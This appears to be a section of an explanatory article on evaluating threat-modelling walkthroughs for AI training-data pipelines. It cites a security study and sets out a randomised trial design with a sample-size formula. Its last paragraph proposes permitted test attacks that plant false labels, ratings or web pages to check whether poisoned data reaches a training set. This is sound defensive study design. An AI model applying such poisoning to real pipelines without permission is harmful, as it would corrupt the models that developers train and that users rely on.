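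### Whether walkthroughs prevent incidents

There appears to be no published study showing that walkthroughs reduce incidents in training-data pipelines. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary security work. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes a study in which Rock Stevens and colleagues introduced threat modelling to 25 practitioners at New York City's Cyber Command, which had not used it before, and reported very accurate results. Stevens's team reported in 2018 that, within 120 days, defences designed by the participants had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts.

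These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group. The same people might have built some of the defences without the training, and if one control had not blocked an intrusion attempt, the next control might have.

A convincing study would randomly assign similar pipelines to a walkthrough using ATLAS or to an ordinary security review of the same length. A third group could get walkthroughs without ATLAS, to separate the effect of the walkthrough from the effect of the catalogue. Researchers would then follow the pipelines for at least a year.

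Counting incidents would be difficult for two reasons. A good walkthrough leads to better monitoring, so the pipelines that had one might report more incidents because their owners notice more. Serious incidents are also rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

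pipelines. If walkthroughs halved the yearly rate of serious incidents from 5% to 2.5%, that would be about 900 pipelines in each group.

Planted attacks would make the study far more practical. With the owners' permission, independent testers could send harmless false labels, ratings or web pages into test copies of every pipeline and record which reached the training set and how quickly anyone noticed. If 60% got through after an ordinary review and 40% after a walkthrough, the study would need about 94 pipelines per group by the same formula, with one attack on each. The testers should choose the attacks without seeing any team's scenarios and include some that are not in ATLAS. Otherwise, teams could do well by preparing for the test instead of protecting their data.
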